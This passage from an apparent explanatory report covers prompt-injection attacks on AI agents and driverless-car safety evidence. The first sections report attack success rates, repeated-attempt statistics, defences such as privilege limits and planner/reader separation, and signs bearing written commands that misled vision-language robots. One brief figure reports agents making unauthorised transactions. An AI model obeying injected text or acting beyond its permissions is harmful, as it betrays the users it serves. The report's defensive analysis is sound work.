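Companies have since tested newer models on attack texts saved from Gray Swan's competitions. Because the texts are fixed, the attacks do not adapt to the model being tested. The table shows these results alongside some from the competition and from Anthropic's own tests. The tests used different attacks and scenarios, so the results cannot be used to rank the models.

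| Model and test | Can the attacker adapt? | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | Yes | 0.5% | 13 of 37 scenarios, in about 12,000 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,130 saved attacks | No | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, the same 1,130 attacks | No | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 saved attacks | No | not given | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
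| Claude Opus 5, coding | Only to earlier models | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser with extra safeguards | Yes, but perhaps not to the safeguards | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol on the same 1,810 attacks. Anthropic reports 20.0% for Sol on the smaller collection. Sol's score thus changed by seven percentage points with the collection of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. Comparisons within one collection are safer and show rapid progress. Astra's rate is less than a third of Sol's, and Opus 5's is 2.0%, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

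OpenAI attacks its models with an automated system called GPT-Red. Hidden instructions in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra's result may be better evidence of resistance to GPT-Red than to attackers with different methods. TechRepublic points out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* that such percentages measure how often attempts succeed in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

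The type of task can affect an agent's vulnerability more than the choice of model. According to VentureBeat, all attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

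Anthropic's web-browsing result needs similarly careful interpretation. Professional testers made 1,290 attempts against Opus 5, and none succeeded with the safeguards on, compared with 3.7% with them off. If the true success rate were 0.2%, about one in 13 tests of this size would still produce no successes. Anthropic also doesn't state whether the testers could practise against the safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which adaptive attackers easily defeated defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

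### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of success and that attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% over ten attempts, about 63% over 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 99.3% over 500. An agent that resists 99% of attacks is therefore poorly protected against anyone who can make hundreds of attempts.

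Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeds 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

Differences between tasks can explain the gap. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task in ten and always fail on the other nine, the average success rate is still 1%. But after 100 attempts at each task, an attacker will almost certainly have broken the vulnerable one, so the share of tasks broken is about 10% instead of 63%.

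Anthropic tested Opus 5 on operating a computer through its screen, with an automated attacker making 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. When the model reasoned at length before acting, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario succeeded, so an attacker who knew to target it would need roughly 13 attempts on average.

Anthropic argues that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact task and that they risk detection with each attempt. This is fair for an attack on one company's private agent, but anyone can subscribe to a popular agent and rehearse on their own account before posting the text that works.

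Even if no attacker tries more than once, a low success rate can produce many successful attacks when many agents are running. If a million agents each read 1,000 outside texts a day, one text in 10,000 contains an attack, and 0.2% of attacks succeed, each agent would fail about once every 14 years, but there would be 200 successful attacks a day across all of them. The developer can measure the success rate, but the share of texts that contain an attack depends on how profitable attacks are. If that share rose to one in 100, there would be 20,000 successful attacks a day.

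### Limiting what an agent can do

Filters can lower the success rate of injection attacks. Anthropic uses probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. In the coding test, they reduced the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. They helped less when Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, where the rate fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. In the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, and it argues that an attacker has to defeat both layers independently. Checking at two points helps, but both layers may still miss the same attack.

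David C recommends relying more on safeguards in ordinary code, which apply regardless of what the model has read. He cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that opens a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

Li and colleagues describe a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. Removing any one of the three is enough to prevent data theft. An agent without private data has nothing secret to leak, but it can't check the user's calendar. Strangers can't instruct an agent that reads no outside material, but that agent can't answer customers' emails. If an agent can only draft replies, it can't send data out, but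 the user has to send each reply.

A more flexible design separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. Another reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and ordinary code passes its answers along and checks where each piece of data may go. The toaster seller could still lie about the price, but could not add a purchase to the plan. CaMeL, a system of this kind built by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop is larger for tasks whose next step depends on what the text says, such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the planning model cannot read the email.

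Developers can also have the agent ask the user before certain actions. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, a broader problem than prompt injection. With a policy that told the model when to ask, unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra made fewer errors without the policy, and its unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3% with it, while its rate of leaking data stayed about the same (4.3% without, 4.5% with). The policy is an instruction, which the model may fail to follow. A program that blocks each payment until the user clicks to approve it is stricter, but people who have to approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading them. The person can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus.

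Limits enforced in code can bound the harm an agent causes. If the payment system rejects anything above 50 euros a day, no web page can make the agent spend more, provided the code has no flaw and the agent has no other way to spend money. The agent can still fail in unforeseen ways, but its designers know roughly how bad the result can be, as with a delivery robot that cannot exceed walking pace. This approach works less well for a programming agent, which needs broad access to be useful. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

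### Written text in front of robots and cars

Some robots and experimental driving systems now use models that interpret both pictures and language, so text in the scene can affect what they do. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a vision-language model identified the apple as an iPod. The model could read text, so the label worked without the kind of carefully calculated pattern used to keep a classifier from recognizing a stop sign.

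In 2025, Luis Burbano and colleagues placed signs with written commands in front of systems that used vision-language models to choose actions. They searched for wording and appearance that worked across many scenes. The signs misled a driving model in about 82% of trials and a drone choosing where to land in 68%. They also misled a small real vehicle. These were research systems, so the rates do not carry over to commercial robotaxis. A sign reader with a fixed list of labels might misclassify an unfamiliar written command, but it cannot carry the command out.

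A robot, like a web agent, cannot ignore all the writing it encounters. A driverless car has to obey a "Road closed" sign that workers put up that morning. But anyone can put up a sign beside a road, and the car may have only context to tell a real sign from a prankster's.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that robots using foundation models need separate safety checks that the model cannot bypass. One check would screen the robot's plans, and another would enforce physical limits on its movements, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. Their paper does not measure how well this design works, and they acknowledge that a physical check cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Such a check would also miss a car that follows a false detour sign, since the car could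 take the wrong road at a legal speed without coming near anything.

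## What testing can and cannot show

A speed limit or a spending cap restricts the harm from one error, but a driverless car at normal speeds can still kill someone, so its developer also has to show that such deaths are rare. The simplest evidence is distance driven without a death. For a robot that repeats one movement on one kind of part in a fenced cell, a long run without failures is good evidence about the next month. It is weaker evidence for a car on public roads, because the software, the traffic and the cities it serves all change while the miles accumulate.

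### The distance needed without a death

Suppose that a fleet is involved in deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A developer with such a record can rule out any rate that would have made it very unlikely. At a confidence level C, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

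n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet causes no more than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of human drivers in the United States, takes about 300 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0, multiplied by 100 million). If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 470 million miles, and with two deaths it rises to about 630 million.

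In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated what this meant for an industry whose largest fleet had 55 cars. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. The last column of the table shows how long their distances would take a fleet that covers four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026.

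| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | 100 cars | Four million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no death occurs | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.3 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| A death rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (50% chance of success) | 5 billion | 225 years | 24 years |
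| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 518 years | 54 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove through test-driving before release that their cars rarely kill people. Testing for more frequent events takes less driving. Human driving results in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

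Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the table's first row. But it accumulated most of them while carrying passengers, so the public took part in the test. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. No driver in the Waymo's position could have prevented the crash, but a count of deaths regardless of blame includes it. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

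A large improvement would take much less driving to demonstrate than the 20% improvement in the table. If driverless cars had a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, about 580 million miles of driving would give a better than 80% chance of showing that their rate is lower.

### What has to stay the same

The formula assumes a constant rate, which requires unchanged software and test roads that resemble the roads of later use.

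*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that a company that changes a single line of the planning code has to start counting test miles again, because the change might have introduced a new failure. By this rule, a version that stays on the road for six weeks at four million miles a week has a record of only 24 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the company can conclude only that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than ten times the human average.

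That is too strict for most updates, which leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that miles driven before an update may still count if a simple safety subsystem catches the errors of the parts that learn, because the overall failure rate may then stay roughly constant while those parts change. The release that introduced Waymo's school-bus fault shows the risk of relying on this.

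The choice of test roads can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a car fails once per 10 million miles on quiet roads and once per million on busy ones. A test with 90% quiet miles would show 0.19 failures per million miles. A service that drives half its miles on busy roads would have 0.55, nearly three times as many. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the same objection to "low value" miles on empty roads.

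Developers can also model how a system changes rather than assume that it stays the same. Software reliability growth models fit a curve to past failures and predict the distance to the next one. Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to 528 occasions over 51 months when Waymo's test cars handed control to a safety driver. Most of the models consistently overestimated or underestimated the distance to the next handover. After correction for past bias, several predicted that the cars would typically go 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next one. Such predictions help a company plan its tests, but they cannot establish that the death rate is very low, because a model's past accuracy is weak evidence that its forecast will be accurate after the latest software change.

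### Adding engineering evidence to road miles

Before a car drives a mile, engineers already know something about its safety from simulations and from checks of its emergency-stop system. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify a belief that detailed. When the data contain few or no deaths, the details that engineers had to invent can determine the result.

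Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version of Zhao and colleagues, engineers state only a goal ε for the death rate and their confidence θ that the car meets it. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. To support a claim that the rate is below p after n miles without a death, the worst case is that a car which meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car which misses it has a rate just above p, where it is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one. The resulting confidence in the claim is

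θ e^(−εn) / (θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for the distance gives

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

The example in the paper uses the human death rate for p and a goal 100 times better.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

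A strong prior can reduce the required testing by 200 million miles compared with the classical calculation, and a weak one adds about as many. The reduction comes from the engineer's confidence before testing. In the last row, which follows from the same formula, an engineer who is already 95% sure needs no road test, so the whole claim rests on the evidence behind the 95%. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has found how to support such strong beliefs for cars that rely on machine learning.

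The method also cannot justify a bound stricter than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive. After one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim that the rate is below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, even with 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The method requires more because the engineers have not said how far below the goal the rate is, so a car that meets the goal could be nearly perfect. A nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone, so one death counts heavily against the belief that the car met the goal.

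Testing can more easily support less demanding claims. A robot that inspects an offshore rig may need only a failure rate below one per 1,000 miles. If assessors are 90% confident before testing that the rate is at least ten times lower than that, they need about 830 miles without failure, compared with 3,000 under the classical formula. Both figures assume that the failure rate stays constant, which is easier for a rig's operator to ensure than for a city.

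### Testing by scenario

Driving on roads is an inefficient way to encounter rare situations, so developers also specify such situations and test each one in simulation or on a track. If they describe a junction by 20 factors, such as rain, the sun's angle and the speed of an oncoming car, and each factor has five possible values, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator that ran 1,000 combinations a second would need about 3,000 years to test them all.

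Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests than trying every combination, because it requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of every other factor. The 20 factors, with five values each, form 190 pairs. Each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. One test covers 190 of them, and about 50 well-chosen tests cover them all.

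Testing conditions in pairs is worthwhile because many faults need only one or two conditions to appear. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues analysed failures in several kinds of software and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of them, and none needed more than six. Driving failures may depend on more conditions at once than failures in a web browser or a medical device. If each condition has five test values, any three conditions have 125 combinations, and 50 tests can cover at most 40% of those. The tests could easily miss a fault that needs heavy rain, low sun and a lorry in the next lane, or one that appears only between two of the five chosen values.

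Tests built from a list of factors cannot cover a factor that nobody listed. If the list has no entry for a person directing traffic, no simulated junction will include one, even when the tests reach 100% pairwise coverage, and adding more combinations of the listed factors would not change this.

Passing every test scenario doesn't show how often a system will fail, because the tests don't reflect how often each situation occurs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that developers may tune a car to its tests, and that even without such tuning, passing them is weak evidence that the car will handle similar scenarios.

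### Making rare events frequent

Importance sampling provides a failure rate without billions of simulated miles. Engineers make dangerous situations more common in the simulator than they are on the road, and then give each crash less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After N runs, the estimated crash probability is

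(1 / N) × sum over all runs of cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the test car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is one in a million per trip, so a simulator that copied real traffic would need about five million trips to produce five crashes. If engineers instead stage a dangerous cut-in on half of all trips, 1,000 trips produce about 500 cut-ins and five crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the staged frequency, which is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash probability is then 5 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

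In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known application of this idea to self-driving cars. They trained simulated background vehicles to behave dangerously at critical moments and normally the rest of the time. To make training feasible, they discarded long uneventful stretches and trained only on the critical moments. They then drove a real car on test tracks while feeding its software the simulated vehicles as if they were on the road. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic.

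The speed depends on knowing p. If dangerous cut-ins actually occur on three trips in 10,000, the estimate in the example is too low by a factor of three, and running the simulator for another year would make it more precise without correcting the error. If the simulator leaves a hazard out, q is zero and the estimate omits that hazard's share of the risk. Deliberate attacks have no stable p, because an attacker adapts to the defence.

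In 2023, Xintao Yan and colleagues trained a traffic simulator on recordings that included a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor. The simulator reproduced the roundabout's rates of crashes and near misses, as well as normal speeds and distances between vehicles. This is good evidence that a simulator can match the traffic at one well-recorded place, but a company that operates across a whole city has to deal with thousands of junctions, most of which have neither years of crash data nor an overhead camera.

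### A simulator that was right about the last version

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator validated for one driving policy may be wrong about the next. Suppose tests confirm the simulator's crash rate for the first policy to within a tiny error. Developers then change the policy, and the new one very occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. The simulated drivers may carry on calmly where real ones would swerve, and the tests could not have revealed this because the old policy never made that manoeuvre.

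By this argument, validation does not carry over automatically. Simulators may still be useful, since a small change in braking may leave everyone's reactions much the same. The three authors worked for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and were proposing an alternative, a set of formal driving rules meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. They say their approach could reach one death per billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to check the sensors. That figure depends on the sensing subsystems failing independently, but one patch of wet snow can make several fail at once.

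Testers who simulate real crashes do not have to invent the traffic. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these reconstructions include only crashes that humans had, so they leave out new kinds, such as a robotaxi that stops and then drags a pedestrian while pulling over.

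### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence now comes from cars in service. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, using police records and estimates of distance driven. It restricts the comparison to passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

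The table gives results through June 2026. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact and Waymo's count as a Poisson variable.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
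| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. An error in the benchmark is more plausible, and the intervals do not account for one. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco's 90% reduction thus depends mainly on the human benchmark. If the true human rate there were half as high, the reduction would be 80%. Removing the correction for unreported injuries also has a modest effect, lowering the overall reduction from 82% to about 74%.

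Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same approach in a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles of driving, but most of them worked for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took data on driverless crashes from federal reports and data on human crashes from state police databases.

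The IIHS team's main task was to make the crash records of automated cars and human drivers comparable, because companies have to report scrapes that a private motorist would ignore. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the team judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 were serious enough for a person to have called the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate of 1.28 per million miles is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%, counting only the chance variation in the 64 crashes.

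The size of the reduction depends on which crashes people are judged likely to report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a written rule for making this judgement, and classed about 27% of crashes as at least possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its reduction would fall from 68% to about 60%, which is still large.

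IIHS also found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco, and a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Waymo's 90% figure for the same city covers injuries over a longer period, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show how much the size of the reduction depends on the outcome measured.

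Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. In a study with Waymo covering 25.3 million miles of autonomous driving, the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

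### Objections to the comparison

When 50 million miles are set against the 222 billion that people drove in the IIHS comparison, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group. As Waymo correctly replies to objections about such imbalances, a benchmark of trillions of miles would be hardly more informative than one of 100 million. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of crashes in the smaller group and the size of the difference, which is why the injury results are firm and the death rate is still unknown.

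**Empty cars.** A robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passenger. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes were empty. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. Among occupied robotaxis, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity. This weakens the injury comparison but cannot explain the airbag results, because airbags also deploy in empty cars and the reduction in deployments is just as large.

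The benchmark is the average driver, so it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that an attentive driver would be a harder test. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are valid because they address different questions. Even if excluding impaired drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower.

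Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo's weighting by location partly corrects for this by comparing driving in the same small areas, but it does not separate a quiet side street from the main road beside it, or day from night.

Waymo was the only company that gave IIHS its mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for its competitors, including Cruise, which accounted for 50 of the crashes. A company with a poor record has less reason to share that figure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) therefore describes the safety advantage as "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal data.

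Jang's study compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate because mileage data is missing. Across all operators, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as it was hit from behind. The language model assigned the right crash type in only 74% of the cases Jang could check, and most of the cars were Waymo's. But the pattern agrees with Waymo's own figures, in which injury crashes at junctions fell by 96% and rear-end injury crashes by only 48%.

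Federal crash data can mislead in both directions. They record 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow, and 159 in which only the other vehicle did. Companies also tow cars that are barely damaged but cannot restart themselves, so these counts don't show that robotaxis suffer more damage. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, serious crashes while reversing appeared ten times as prominent as among human drivers, but there were none when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

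### A low injury rate and failures that recur

Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet it has recalled its software repeatedly. Most of the failures behind the recalls do not appear in the injury figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the 11 closed-lane events in the autumn.

Suppose a fault makes a fleet do something dangerous once per million miles, and one such event in 1,000 injures someone. The fault adds 0.001 injury crashes per million miles to a rate of 0.67, an increase of 0.15% that no crash statistic could detect. But a fleet that drives four million miles a week would do the dangerous thing about 200 times a year and injure someone about once every five years. If the event is driving past a school bus, the person hurt is likely to be a child. A regulator can reasonably act on the 200 events without disputing the injury rate.

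Crash counts leave out some harm. Waymo counts only collisions in which something touches its car, as police records do for human drivers, so comparing the two leaves out the ambulance delays in San Francisco.

### New cities and new software

Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so the results do not apply to freeway driving. Its cities also get little or no snow. The crash record therefore provides no evidence about a first winter in a snowy city, for which the developer depends on track tests, simulation and caution.

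For ordinary streets in a new city, the old record is relevant but incomplete. Insurers handle such cases with credibility weighting, an approach that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies to driverless cars. They estimate the new rate as

Z × (rate in the new city) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere), with Z = m / (m + K)

Here m is the distance driven in the new city, and K depends on how much crash rates differ between cities. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere and 2.0 per million miles over its first two million miles in the new city. If K is six million miles, Z is 0.25 and the estimate is about 1.0. If cities were more alike, K would be larger and the estimate would be closer to 0.7. The company has data from only a handful of cities, all of which it chose, so K is largely a guess.

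Local evidence on injuries accumulates fairly quickly. In its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had about seven injury crashes, compared with 56 expected from human drivers. It had none with serious injuries, compared with an expected 1.9, but a fleet no better than human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time.

The same holds for a new software release. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and four million miles a week, Waymo can expect about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If a release doubled the injury rate, the count would rise to about 21, and the company would probably notice within a month or so. But if a release caused the cars to drive past stopped school buses, the count would stay at about 11 and would not reveal the fault.

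## Operating limits, runtime monitors and safe stops

Tests are run on past software, streets and weather, so some of a driverless car's faults will appear only in service. An operator can reduce the harm by keeping the car out of conditions it may not handle, adding a monitor that can take over, and giving the car a safe way to stop. These measures are fairly simple in a fenced robot cell, but on a public road, operating limits and monitors depend on recognising what is around the car, and a stopped car may be in danger or in the way.

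### Writing and enforcing an operational design domain

A written operational design domain (ODD) sets a limit for each condition. The standard ISO 34503 sorts the conditions into scenery (such as roads and tunnels), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). The table shows part of an invented ODD for a robotaxi.

| Condition | Limit | How the operator enforces it | How the limit could fail |
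|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped streets with speed limits up to 40 mph | The route planner excludes all others | Workers have closed a lane since the last map update |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm an hour | Staff watch forecasts and weather radar | A cloudburst arrives before the next update |
| Visibility | At least 100 m | The car measures it | A fog bank lies beyond the next bend |
| Standing water | No deeper than 10 cm | The car's sensors detect it | The car cannot tell how deep the water is |

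Ordinary code can enforce a limit on which roads the car may use, because the operator chooses the routes. The operator can't control the depth of a flood, so the car has to detect when it has reached the edge of its domain. A written limit on floodwater therefore helps little if the car detects floodwater badly. Tesla's degradation detector similarly had to detect fog and glare. An out-of-distribution detector may not help either, since a flooded street can look much like the wet streets in the training data.

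A camera shows only the surface of the water, and water 5 cm deep can look much like water 50 cm deep. A car weighing 2,200 kg with an underside of 8 square metres starts to float when the water rises about 28 cm above that underside, and a current can push it sideways in shallower water. A car with a detailed map could estimate the depth from where the water's edge meets the road. If the road is 12.0 m above sea level at that edge and 11.4 m at the bottom of the dip, the water is 60 cm deep at the bottom. This works only if the water is still, the map is accurate and the flood has not washed the road away.

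Separate limits also permit any combination of individually acceptable conditions, such as 9 mm of rain an hour at night with 110 m visibility. An operator can exclude only the bad combinations it has thought of.

Robotaxis normally operate under substantial limits. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Tesla's service operates only in Texas and Florida, and Waymo's northernmost area is Denver. Waymo opened there in September but was still testing its cars in snow in late November. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes similar restrictions on research systems. A hospital triage system suggests diagnoses but leaves the judgement to a clinician, and a drone for inspecting mines retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal.

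### Waymo's flooded-road recall

Floods were a known problem when Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio in early 2026. According to Government Technology, Waymo cars had already got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers on board, including during a storm in September 2025, though nobody was hurt.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The flood swept the car away, and crews recovered it from Salado Creek days later (Pope, 2026, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*). Texas Public Radio reported in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) that this was one of two flood-related incidents that led Waymo to pause its service in the city.

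The sensors had mostly worked, and the error was in the response. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle but not for a flood. Stopping for all water, however, can hold up traffic. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

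On the day of the San Antonio accident, Waymo narrowed the operating domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles as an interim remedy. It excluded more kinds of weather and changed the maps to keep cars away from higher-speed roads when and where floods were likely. On 24 April the company decided to issue a recall. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, required an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

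The new limits depended on advance warning of floods. On 20 May a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car drove into the water and got stuck. This happened before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood alert and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

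In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger named Knudsen described how her car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo told the newspaper that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. The company did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which weather limits would not cover.

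Waymo had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. But it then paused service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Passenger service in San Antonio did not resume until September. By then, Waymo had made its alerts react faster to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). These changes appear to be the final remedy promised in the recall report. In October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem and opened the San Antonio service to everyone.

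On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled on a flooded road, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A third stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, forcing other cars to drive around it. The update may have made the cars less likely to drive into deep water, but these incidents suggest that they still could not reliably tell which water was safe to cross, or stop somewhere harmless.

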